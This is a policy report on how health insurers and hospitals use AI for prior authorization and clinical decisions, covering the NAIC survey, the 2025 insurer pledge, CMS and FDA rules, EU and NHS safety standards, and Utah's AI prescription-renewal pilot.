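The NAIC survey is the most detailed public account of how insurers use these tools. Sixteen states sent it to large health insurers in October 2024 and asked for answers by January 2025. Of the 93 companies that responded, 78 (84 percent) were using AI or machine learning somewhere in their health insurance business.

The 84 percent were not necessarily all using language models or anything like them, because the survey counted generalized linear models, a family of ordinary statistical methods (Humphreys, 2025, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*). It left out scorecards that follow fixed rules, although those can affect patients too.

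The table gives the answers of the 76 companies that sell individual major medical insurance. "In production" means the company had put the tool into use.

| Task | Using, planning or exploring | In production |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a service needs prior authorization | 26 | 7 |
| Reviewing requests for approval | 52 | 29 |
| Reviewing requests for denial | 9 | 4 |
| Other prior authorization work, such as intake and reading records | 20 | 9 |
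| Checking whether a patient followed "step therapy" rules, which require trying certain treatments first | 16 | 9 |
| Deciding whether a patient is eligible for a benefit | 20 | 10 |

Interest in approvals was strongest for outpatient medical care, which 49 of the 52 companies selected. Beyond coverage decisions, 39 companies were using or considering AI to detect fraud by medical providers, and 61 percent were using or considering it for disease management programs. The pattern was similar in employer coverage, where 45 of the 66 companies selling large-group plans were using or considering AI for approvals and 5 for denials.

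Four companies have denial tools in production, so it is too simple to say that the industry uses AI only for approvals. These tools don't necessarily contradict AHIP's survey, since a clinician may review what they produce.

The exact numbers are uncertain. When asked generally about prior authorization, only 18 companies said they had AI in production, which is hard to reconcile with the 29 that reported using it for approvals in the individual market alone. Mello and colleagues cite the survey as finding that 37 percent of insurers used AI for prior authorization, but that percentage matches the survey's counts only if it includes 16 companies that expected to start within a year. Many of them have probably started by now.

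Most of the 84 companies reported checking their models, but 15 said they didn't document the accuracy of the models' outcomes, and 21 said they didn't test those outcomes for bias. The states had agreed not to use the answers to judge whether companies were complying with the law, which probably made the companies more candid.

### The June 2025 pledge and its first year

In June 2025, insurers turned their case into six public commitments covering plans that insure nearly eight in ten Americans (HHS, 2025). CMS counted 58 insurers that signed. A year later, KFF Health News' *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* examined the results.

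| Commitment | Due | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Require prior authorization less often | January 1, 2026 | Insurers reported an 11 percent reduction, or 6.5 million fewer prior authorizations. |
| Honor a previous insurer's approval for 90 days | January 1, 2026 | Insurers said they were doing so for in-network care. |
| Explain denials clearly and help patients with next steps | January 1, 2026 | Insurers reported clearer letters. An advocate who helps patients appeal still saw contradictory explanations. |
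| Have a clinician review every denial on clinical grounds | Already in effect | Insurers described this as existing practice. |
| Adopt a standard format for electronic requests | January 1, 2027 | Insurers agreed on standards for 66 services, but eight signers of the pledge did not join. |
| Answer at least 80 percent of approvals in real time | 2027 | Not yet due. |

The 11 percent reduction is the most concrete result, but AHIP didn't tell KFF Health News which services insurers dropped or how much each insurer cut. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) puts the reduction in Medicare Advantage at more than 15 percent. In Physicians Practice's *Prior authorization a year after the insurer pledge* (2026), physicians report almost no change. Both accounts could be true, since the AMA says a physician completes 39 requests a week, and an 11 percent cut would remove about four of them.

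The 80 percent target applies only to requests that providers submit electronically with all the necessary documents. If providers still sent 45 percent of requests by hand, and every electronic request were complete, an insurer with a 97 percent approval rate could meet the target by approving about 43 percent of all its requests in real time. That would still be double the 2024 level.

The target also counts only approvals, so slow denials don't lower an insurer's score. An insurer that approves 100 requests, 75 of them instantly, scores 75 percent and misses the target. If it denied seven of the slow ones instead, its score would rise to 81 percent. Nobody has shown that insurers would do this, but a target covering all decisions would remove the incentive.

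The eight insurers that didn't sign the April 2026 update on electronic standards were Alignment Health Plan, EmblemHealth, HealthFirst, Independent Health, Medica, MVP Health Care, Point32Health and SummaCare. Most told KFF Health News that they still supported reform. Medica cited a technical and operational hurdle. Alignment objected to sharing confidential member information through a third party. After reporters asked EmblemHealth why it hadn't signed, it said it would.

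An insurer may still refuse to pay after a fast approval. Independent Health approved Jocelyn Austin's admission to an addiction treatment center, then refused to pay for the care, and the center billed her more than $12,000. The insurer told KFF Health News that the services differed from the ones it had authorized and that the records didn't support the bill. It had warned in its approval letters that authorization did not guarantee payment. The pledge does not prevent insurers from refusing to pay for care they have approved.

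No one outside the industry appears to be enforcing the pledge either. CMS's administrator, Mehmet Oz, had spoken of public dashboards, but none existed by July 2026. Representative Greg Murphy, a Republican physician who had appeared at the announcement, said the pledge had "no teeth". The pledge has nonetheless spread to some self-funded employer plans, which state insurance laws generally can't regulate. LaPointe (2026), in *5 major companies pledge faster, electronic prior authorizations*, reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and other employers agreed in October to reform prior authorization in their self-funded plans.

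### Federal deadlines

The National Health Law Program's *Voluntary Industry Prior Authorization Commitments* points out that several of the insurers' commitments repeat requirements in a rule that CMS finalized in early 2024. The rule covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program, and much of it also applies to plans on the federal insurance marketplace.

CMS's *Electronic Prior Authorization* sets out the schedule. Since 2026, insurers have had 72 hours to decide urgent requests for medical services and seven calendar days for standard ones. They must give providers a reason for each denial and publish figures on their decisions every year. In 2027 they must open electronic connections that let providers' record systems send requests directly and let insurers exchange information when a patient changes plans. In April 2026 CMS proposed extending the rule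 to drugs, with limits of 24 hours for urgent requests and 72 hours for others by October 2027.

Ruth's insurer could therefore keep her waiting in the hospital for three days without missing the deadline for an urgent request. Approve-only software could shorten that wait if her case is clear. The deadlines could do more harm to a complicated request, because an insurer still missing a document on the last day may find it easier to deny than to approve.

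The electronic connections will probably arrive unevenly. Only one in ten insurers and other payers was completely ready for the January 2027 deadline, according to a survey that Heath reported in November. Patients also can't use the first public figures to find out whether an insurer is unusually strict about nursing stays. Insurers combined all services into single totals and didn't have to report why they denied requests, according to a KFF analysis cited in Becker's *Insurers have cut prior auth requirements by 11%*.

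### Software on both sides

Hospitals and doctors are automating their side as well. Physicians spend an estimated 12 to 13 hours a week on prior authorization requests, so they have good reason to want a program that drafts the letters. KFF describes providers using generative AI to write visit notes and prepare material for requests, and patients using it to write appeals. Nineteen insurers in the individual market told NAIC that they intended to require network providers to use systems that include AI.

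Healthcare Economist (2026) reports that AI has lowered the cost of each request but increased the number of exchanges. "Bots don't get tired of asking questions, so my review queue keeps growing," one provider said. AI helps most with simple cases, and people still decide many of the complicated ones. The price of the AI may cancel some or all of the savings.

Insurers and providers both have a financial incentive to keep automating. *AI as Administrative Infrastructure* (2026) describes an "automation arms race" in which insurers automate cost control because they save a payment whenever a denial stands, and providers automate their response. Medicare's WISeR pilot creates a related incentive by paying contractors from savings.

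Automation on both sides could also weaken the check. If a hospital's program has the insurer's criteria, it can write a letter that addresses each one, and the insurer's program may approve the request because the wording fits. A hallucinated course of physical therapy could get Ann's scan approved as easily as a real one. The insurer can guard against this by comparing the letter with her medical record, but AI may have drafted the notes in that record too.

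Patients may benefit most from easier appeals. Patients and providers appealed fewer than one in five of the skilled nursing denials that the inspector general studied. If software made it easy to appeal all of them, many more patients might get care that an insurer had wrongly refused. Insurers would also have more than five times as many appeals to review, and they would be under pressure to automate that work too.

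## The case for proving a tool safe before and during use

Insurers' approve-only systems and laws that require clinician involvement both depend on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Device regulators, safety engineers and hospital standards bodies are less confident that a person will catch them. They want developers to test a tool before it affects a patient, a regulator or hospital to approve it for a stated use, and someone to keep checking it while it is in use.

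### Why a reviewer can't rescue a bad tool

Suppose a program wrongly recommends ending 100 of every 1,000 nursing stays, and reviewers catch 60 of those mistakes. The other 40 patients lose care they need. If the program made only 20 such mistakes and reviewers caught the same share, 8 patients would lose care. To get the same result with the original program, reviewers would have to catch 92 of its 100 mistakes.

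Reviewers also tend to look where the software points them. The FDA's guidance for developers, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), describes how automation bias leads people to follow incorrect advice or fail to act because nothing prompted them. If the ECG program misses Ruth's weak heart, nothing prompts her doctor to look again.

Safety engineers therefore try to remove a hazard by design before they rely on people to watch for it. If a length-of-stay model has no data on patients' homes, its developer could stop it from giving a date for people who live alone. That would protect Ruth better than training reviewers to be careful.

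### When decision support counts as a medical device

In the United States, the FDA reviews clinical software before sale only if it is a medical device, which broadly means a product intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress narrowed that definition to exclude clinical decision support software that meets all four of the conditions below. The examples come from the FDA's guidance.

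| To stay outside device rules, the software must | Meets the condition | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Not analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern from a sensor | Uses a radiologist's written report of a scan | Locates a suspected nodule on the scan itself |
| Work with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or published guidelines | Uses one blood glucose result from a laboratory | Uses a sensor's glucose readings every 30 minutes |
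| Offer recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment | Ranks treatment options for an irregular heartbeat | Calculates an insulin dose for a patient |
| Let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on it | Matches a kidney patient's record to named treatment guidelines | Sounds an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection |

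Ruth's ECG program is a medical device because it analyzes the electrical trace. Software that estimates blood flow from CT scans is also a device. The FDA clears most such products by comparing them with a similar device already on the market. Each clearance covers a stated use, so a program cleared to flag a weak heartbeat is not cleared to decide whether Ruth is fit for surgery.

The condition about independent review is the most demanding. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language which data the software uses, how they tested it and in which patients, and that the software show when information is missing. In one FDA example, a program trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics lists follow-up options after a mammogram. It is still a device because the doctor can't tell what it took from the patient's record, whether the developers tested it on separate cases, or which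 variables drove its recommendation.

These conditions concern whether a doctor can check the software, not whether it is accurate. A mediocre program with a clear explanation for its output can therefore reach patients without FDA review, while a more accurate program that can't provide one needs review. The exclusion relies on the clinician to catch errors, a safeguard that safety engineers distrust. The FDA limits that reliance for critical, time-sensitive decisions, where it doesn't accept that a clinician can independently check the software. This is why the sepsis alarm counts as a device.

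### What changed in January 2026

The FDA's 2022 guidance drew complaints that it imposed conditions missing from the statute. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists the current chairman of the Senate health committee among the critics. The agency issued a revision on January 6, 2026, without first seeking public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes this large. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The FDA issued a version with a minor correction on January 29 and lists it as final.

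The main change relaxes enforcement for software that gives a single answer. The FDA still considers a specific directive to be more than a recommendation, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. Its examples show how a small change to a product can bring it back under FDA oversight.

| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA still oversees |
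|---|---|
| Predicts future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts such an event within the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a particular antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Assigns patients with chronic low back pain to one type of care | Does the same for acute back pain after an injury |
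| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in the hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

The cases on the right are more urgent or use harder data, so the FDA has kept its focus on the tools most likely to cause sudden harm. But a bad antibiotic recommendation can also kill a patient. The developer makes the first judgment about whether only one choice was appropriate, and nobody outside the company has to confirm it.

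Makers of nearly identical products have reached opposite conclusions about whether they are selling a device, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims (2026). A product can also become a device later, when its developer adds a feature that predicts risk. The Cures Act requires the FDA to report every two years on the risks and benefits of the software the Act excludes from the definition of a device. For the 2026 report, the agency asked in July for evidence on subjects including user training, alert fatigue and overreliance. Such reports can reveal a pattern of harm only after patients have been exposed to it.

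### Approving a tool that keeps changing

Approval before sale works best for a product that stays the same, but developers often retrain AI models. The FDA therefore lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes, how the manufacturer will test them, and their risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one, as Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains. The maker of Ruth's ECG program might plan to retrain it on more women over 80 and release the new version only if it misses no more weak hearts than the old one. The maker would need a new application to have the program detect a different disease. The FDA published the final guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

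Guidance on the whole life of a product is less settled. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) has been a draft since January 7, 2025. It covers devices from design through monitoring after sale, and calls for performance testing, risk management plans and labels that explain the software's limits, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that in October it moved to the top list for fiscal 2027. Manufacturers must still report deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices, but they have no final guidance on how to monitor an AI model for gradual decline in performance.

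The agency also plans to issue draft guidance on generative AI in fiscal 2027. As a first step, it released a discussion paper on August 18, 2026 that rates risk by how independently the software acts and how badly a wrong output could hurt someone, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A program that drafts Ruth's discharge summary for her doctor to edit would rank low on independence, while one that changed her heart medication on its own would rank high on both independence and potential harm.

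On January 7, 2026, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The FDA's January 29 guidance still refers developers to an international regulators' document with the same title as the withdrawn guidance, so developers can still follow that method.

### Why coverage software escapes review

A developer could sell the same length-of-stay model to Ruth's hospital and to her insurer. If the hospital uses it to help her doctor plan her rehabilitation, the four conditions determine whether the FDA reviews it. If the insurer uses it to help decide how long to pay, the FDA generally doesn't review it, even though ending payment could send her home sooner than her doctor would. State insurance regulators can ask about the model's testing, but they generally don't approve it before use.

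The gap has two legal causes. A device is defined by its intended use, which must be to diagnose or treat disease, and an insurer can argue that its software is used only to decide who pays. The effects of the software's output don't change that definition. Ruth's doctor can still keep her in the facility, though that means little to a patient who can't afford the bill.

The Cures Act also excludes software for "administrative support of a health care facility". The FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) quotes the statute's examples, which include claims information and "determination of health benefit eligibility". The FDA's *Step 2*, part of an online guide for developers, labels such software "likely not a device".

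This exclusion does not clearly apply to coverage algorithms. An insurer may not count as a health care facility, and checking whether Ruth's plan includes nursing care is different from judging whether she medically needs another week of it. If the FDA tried to regulate a coverage algorithm, a court would have to decide whether "eligibility" includes judgments of medical need.

Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, thinks the FDA should try to regulate coverage algorithms. The Regulatory Review's *Algorithms Deny Humans Health Care* (2025) summarizes her argument that these algorithms are devices because they effectively make treatment decisions. She argues that the exclusion for decision support software doesn't apply to them, because insurers keep the algorithms' workings secret and no one can review the basis for a denial. She adds that software likely to have serious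 health consequences loses the exclusion anyway. This last argument is weaker because software loses the exclusion that way only after the government makes a formal finding about it and allows the public to comment.

The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care* (2026) describes two remedies that Oliva proposes in case the FDA's authority is in doubt. The agency could interpret "intended use" to include software that controls access to treatment, or Congress could amend the law to name coverage software. An amendment would be much safer, because federal courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024, and insurers would have a good chance of overturning a new interpretation. A senator released draft legislation in October 2026 that would give the FDA new authority over AI, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

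FDA review would solve only part of the problem. A model can apply an insurer's criteria perfectly and still harm patients if the criteria are too strict, and the FDA has no power over insurers' criteria. The agency would also need a new measure of success. It can compare an ECG program's output with an ultrasound of the heart, but for a length-of-stay model, someone has to find out whether patients were safe when payment stopped, and insurers rarely have a reason to check.

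### How Europe and the NHS draw the line

Under the EU's medical device rules, software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs an assessment by an independent body before sale, with no exclusion for software that a doctor can check. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including risk management, record-keeping, accuracy testing and human oversight. The people overseeing such a system must be able to stay aware of automation bias.

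An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before many of the duties were due to begin.

| Use of AI | High-risk under the AI Act? | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Medical software that needs independent assessment under the device rules | Yes | August 2, 2028 |
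| Sorting emergency patients by urgency | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
| Deciding, for a public authority, who is eligible for health services or benefits | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for health insurance | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
| Deciding whether a private insurer pays for a treatment | Not listed by name | None specific to high-risk AI, unless another entry applies |

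Europe therefore has a smaller version of the American gap. A public sickness fund that used AI to refuse a hip patient's rehabilitation would probably fall under the Act, but a private insurer might not. The device rules apply in the meantime, so the postponement affects clinical tools less than it affects tools for benefits and insurance.

In England, the National Health Service (NHS) bases its safety requirements for health software on the harm it could do to patients, whether or not the software is a medical device. The standard DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of health IT, and DCB0160 applies to the hospital or other organization that puts it into use. Each must appoint a clinical safety officer (a registered clinician trained in risk management), keep a log of hazards, and write a safety case. The hospital adds local knowledge to the manufacturer's understanding of how its program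 fails. For example, the hospital may know that only one nurse covers the ward at night and might not hear an alert.

The NHS standards are already in force, and they cover the setting in which people use a tool as well as the tool itself. But they set no minimum accuracy, and the organization that wants the software largely judges its own safety case. The EU requires an outside assessor for most medical software, but that assessor doesn't check how staff use it on the ward.

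### A safety case for a length-of-stay model

American insurers can use the method in the NHS standards, although the NHS did not design the standards for them. The example below, with invented figures, is for the model that predicted 16 days for Ruth. The model's stated use is to choose the date when a clinician reviews a hip patient's stay. The insurer may not use it to set the date when payment ends.

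| Part of the case | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Payment stops while Ruth still needs nursing care, and she goes home and falls. |
| Cause | The model learned from stays that earlier denials had cut short, so its dates are too early. It has no data on stairs or help at home. |
| Severity | "Major" on the NHS scale, which covers the death or permanent disability of one patient. |
| Control | The developer trains the model only on stays that ended when the care team judged the patient ready. The reviewer never sees the predicted date, and must record the therapist's latest findings and the patient's situation at home before denying more days. |
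| Evidence | In a trial run, reviewers decide as usual but the insurer keeps paying. Independent clinicians examine 3,000 stays that the reviewers would have ended and find none that would have ended unsafely. |
| Trigger for withdrawal | Every quarter, independent clinicians examine 200 randomly chosen stays that the insurer ended. Two unsafe endings stop the use of the model, as does one death or serious injury that an investigation traces to it. |

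Even if reviewers find no unsafe endings in 3,000 stays, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 1,000, at about 95 percent confidence. This limit comes from a common rule of thumb, which divides 3 by the number of cases.

The quarterly audit is less precise. If the true rate of unsafe endings is 1 in 1,000, two will turn up by chance in about 2 percent of quarters. If the rate rises tenfold, the audit has only about a 60 percent chance of detecting the rise in any one quarter. A larger sample would detect it sooner but cost more. The audit has to use a random sample, because so few patients appeal that a count of successful appeals would miss most of the harm.

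A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise that doesn't test whether the system is safe. After a fire on a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan killed all 14 people on board in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An insurer that saves money from short stays has an even stronger reason to conclude that its tool is safe, so a regulator or an independent assessor should examine the evidence. The safety case also stops applying if reviewers find a way to see the predicted date and start treating it as a deadline.

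### What American hospitals and insurers must do now

American hospitals have no general duty to write a safety case. The closest equivalent is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, guidance that the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI published in September 2025. The Joint Commission accredits most American hospitals, and the coalition brings together health systems and technology companies. The two organizations advise hospitals to put someone in charge of AI, assess each tool for risk and bias, train staff, protect patients' data and tell patients when AI affects their care. They also advise hospitals to monitor tools in use and report safety problems confidentially. Sharing these reports helps reveal defects, because a missed heart condition can look like bad luck until twenty are traced to the same program. The guidance is voluntary, and a hospital can ignore it without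 losing its accreditation.

Hospitals need information from developers to do any of this. Since January 2025, federal rules have required makers of certified health record software to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply, including its intended use, the data behind it, how well it performed in tests and how the developer maintains it. The rules set no minimum performance, but they let a hospital find out if a developer tested a tool only on patients much younger than Ruth. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider cut to its rules for record software. Developers could then stop disclosing this information, though those that want to stay outside device regulation would still have a reason to disclose much of it, because the FDA expects doctors to be able to review the basis for a recommendation.

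The federal civil rights rules that make insurers check their tools for discrimination also apply to hospitals. Since May 2025, organizations that receive federal health funds have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar traits as inputs. This is one of the few federal duties that cover both an ECG program and a coverage algorithm.

The main weakness of the duty to look for discrimination is its focus on a tool's inputs. A model that estimates need from past costs, like those that underestimated Black patients' needs, requires no data on race. The rules' general ban on discrimination would still apply to such a model, but the duty might not. A hospital or insurer has to compare results between groups to find this kind of bias.

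### The cost to small hospitals

All this testing costs money, and a rural hospital with 25 beds may have no data scientist and nobody free to serve as safety officer. Strict rules could also reduce its choice of products. CPI's *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that the FDA's life-cycle approach favors vendors that can afford to comply and speeds up consolidation among device makers. With fewer vendors, a small hospital would probably pay more.

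Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has proposed regulating AI that academic medical centers build and use themselves under different rules from commercial devices. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that three experts it interviewed supported the proposal. The plan would help large teaching hospitals more than small ones, which mostly buy their software.

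A small hospital couldn't produce the main evidence even if it had the money. If it treats 150 hip fractures a year and sees no harmful errors, the error rate could still plausibly be as high as 2 percent by the rule of thumb. Collecting 3,000 cases would take it 20 years. Vendors, or groups of hospitals that pool their records, have to do that work. The NHS standards already divide the job roughly this way, with the manufacturer analyzing the product and the hospital analyzing its own setting.

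The local checks are cheaper. Staff at the small hospital would confirm that the program receives the right data, that its alerts reach somebody at night, and that a clinician reviews a few randomly chosen cases every month. Neighboring hospitals could share a safety officer. The effort should also depend on the possible harm, so a program that schedules appointments would need far less than a sepsis alarm.

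Some hospitals won't be able to test and monitor an AI tool themselves. An ECG program may help patients most where there is no cardiologist to read the trace, which is also where a wrong reading is most likely to go unnoticed. Exempting small hospitals from the checks would leave those patients with the least protection. Public money for shared testing and monitoring would let these hospitals use the tool with the checks in place.

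## The case for lighter rules and one national standard

A central argument for lighter regulation is that testing requirements can harm patients by keeping useful AI out of hospitals. A rural hospital that can't afford to test an ECG program may decide to do without it, and some of its patients will then go home with undetected weak hearts. Supporters would add few duties specific to AI, because existing law already covers bad decisions by insurers and doctors. They would also replace differing state AI laws with one national standard, which the Trump administration has pressed for. Utah has tested how much human review a medical AI needs.

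### What existing law already covers

An insurer that wrongly ends a patient's nursing stay can be liable under state law on claims, whether the mistake came from a physician, a fixed rule or a language model. Malpractice law likewise applies to a doctor who carelessly follows a wrong ECG reading. KFF notes that all 50 states also ban unfair or deceptive business practices. Attorneys general enforce these bans, and some states also let consumers sue. In 2024 the Massachusetts attorney general issued an advisory on how the state's consumer protection, civil rights and privacy laws apply to AI.

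Under general laws, a regulator also does not have to prove that a program was AI or that its output was the "sole basis" of a denial.

State insurance regulators took this approach in the model bulletin they adopted in December 2023 (NAIC, 2023). Insurers' decisions still must not be "inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory", whatever tools they use. But regulators also expect each insurer to keep a written program for managing its AI, under senior managers who answer to the board.

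| Subject | What the insurer should have | What an examiner may request |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | Rules for each stage of a system's life, from design to retirement, and a process for telling consumers that AI is in use | The written program, procedures and training materials |
| Models | An inventory of predictive models, with a description of each one's purpose and development | The inventory, and details of the data behind any model under investigation |
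| Testing | Validation, retesting as necessary, and checks for "model drift", a decline in performance as conditions change | Test and audit records, and the thresholds the insurer used |
| Vendors | A process for vetting outside software and data | Contracts, vetting records and audits of the vendor |

An insurer could test the model that predicted 16 days for Ann by checking whether it performs as well on new patients as it did during development, or by comparing its predictions with experts' judgments. An insurer that bought the model remains responsible for the decisions it makes with it. The bulletin suggests contracts that let the insurer audit the vendor and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators, but only "where appropriate and available", so an insurer can still buy from a vendor that refuses these terms.

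Without help from Congress, about half the states have issued guidance based on the bulletin, so an insurer can use much the same program in all of those states.

The bulletin is weaker than the table suggests. It sets no minimum accuracy, and it lets insurers show by other means that they comply with the law. Each insurer matches its controls to its own assessment of the risk, which takes into account how much humans are involved in the final decision. An insurer could argue that a physician's signature justifies lighter testing, even if the physician signs after forty seconds.

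The bulletin also measures potential harm by its "economic impact" on the consumer. If Ann goes home too early and breaks her other hip, the definition covers her bills but not her injury. This is a poor measure for decisions about medical care, though it may be adequate for car insurance, which the bulletin also covers. Insurance trade groups still objected to parts of the text, complaining that the word "bias" did not match the legal standard their industry uses, according to AM Best's *NAIC Executive Committee Adopts AI Bulletin Leaving ‘Bias’ in Text* (2023).

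### Utah's test of AI prescription renewals

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it waive specific rules for a company during a limited trial. In January 2026 the state announced a trial with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI would renew prescriptions, eventually without a doctor deciding each case. State and federal laws technically don't allow this, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA signaled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

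Supporters argue that the existing system already harms patients. Medical Economics (2026) quotes one supporter's example of a patient who runs out of blood pressure pills, waits three weeks for an appointment and skips doses, which raises the risk of a stroke. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medication as prescribed. It also reports that 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

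Faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths. In an interview for Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle attributed about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. His examples included patients who can't afford the drug, and an AI renewal doesn't lower its price.

The office makes a better argument when it compares the AI with ordinary practice. Doctors often approve renewals from a queue without looking closely at recent test results, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without a doctor's authorization. The office concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because a pharmacist may know the patient and because medical records matter most in chronic illness, which the pilot covers.

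Suppose Ann lives in Utah and has no refills left for lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. The procedure is in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026):

1. Ann proves her identity and uploads a photograph of her pill bottle.
2. The system checks a national record of dispensed prescriptions for a newer prescription or a different dose.
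3. It asks Ann whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health.
4. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, it renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days and tells the pharmacist that an AI system issued the renewal.
5. If the records conflict, the case is complex or her answers suggest a complication, it sends the case to a physician licensed in Utah. Ann or her pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

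The AI can't start a new drug or change a dose. It works from a list of about 190 medicines, which excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and, according to the office, drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

Physicians do less of the checking as the pilot advances.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
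| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, and escalated cases every quarter |

Published accounts of these phases differ. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would make the first phase much longer. Fierce Healthcare describes a second phase in which the company checks only 10 percent of cases.

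The samples in the agreement are small for a safety test. If physicians find no harmful renewals among the first 250 patients, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2 percent, by the same rule of thumb as for the nursing stays. If they find none among all 1,250 patients, it could be as high as about 0.25 percent. In phase three, the monthly review would miss at least 90 percent of wrong renewals.

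### What the pilot has found so far

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarizes the state's published results from the first five months. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72 and sent 28 to a physician. Physicians agreed with about 66 of the 72 recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, on the other 6 or so. They judged about 9 of the 28 escalations overcautious.

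A second physician then reviewed the renewals the first had questioned. When approval by either physician counted as agreement, the agreement rate rose from 91 to 97 percent. This method could only raise the rate, because a renewal the first physician had accepted could not count against the AI. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the Medical Licensing Board, gives a fairer comparison, reporting that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other.

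The reviewers worked with Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information its AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask Ann about dizziness, her reviewer would probably not know about it either. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet. After seven months, the pilot was still in phase one, so a physician was approving every renewal. The results are therefore limited evidence of how safe the AI would be on its own or how many missed doses it prevents.

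### Physicians' objections

In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the program immediately. The signers complained that the board learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every refill is a chance to adjust a dose, notice a side effect or stop a drug that no longer helps. The state refused the next day because physicians were still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

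National bodies object mainly to the later phases. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that medicine also involves "judgment, context, and accountability". The American College of Physicians (2026) argues that agreement rates alone don't establish safety, and opposes autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows they are safe, effective and fair. It wants researchers to check whether the AI misses important problems, which a comparison with physicians who see the same information can't reveal.

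Some of the criticism led to changes in the pilot. In its May memorandum, the office proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and requiring laboratory results for several blood thinners and for the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone. These proposals undercut its claim that the list already excluded drugs that need laboratory monitoring. The state later told the board that it had removed one drug and clarified the process for others.

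The pilot also tests the claim that existing malpractice law is enough. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals, and the state later reported updates to the terms. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI. However, Michelle Mello, the Stanford law professor who led the study of insurers' AI, said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not settled who is liable, mostly because no one has asked them to decide the question.

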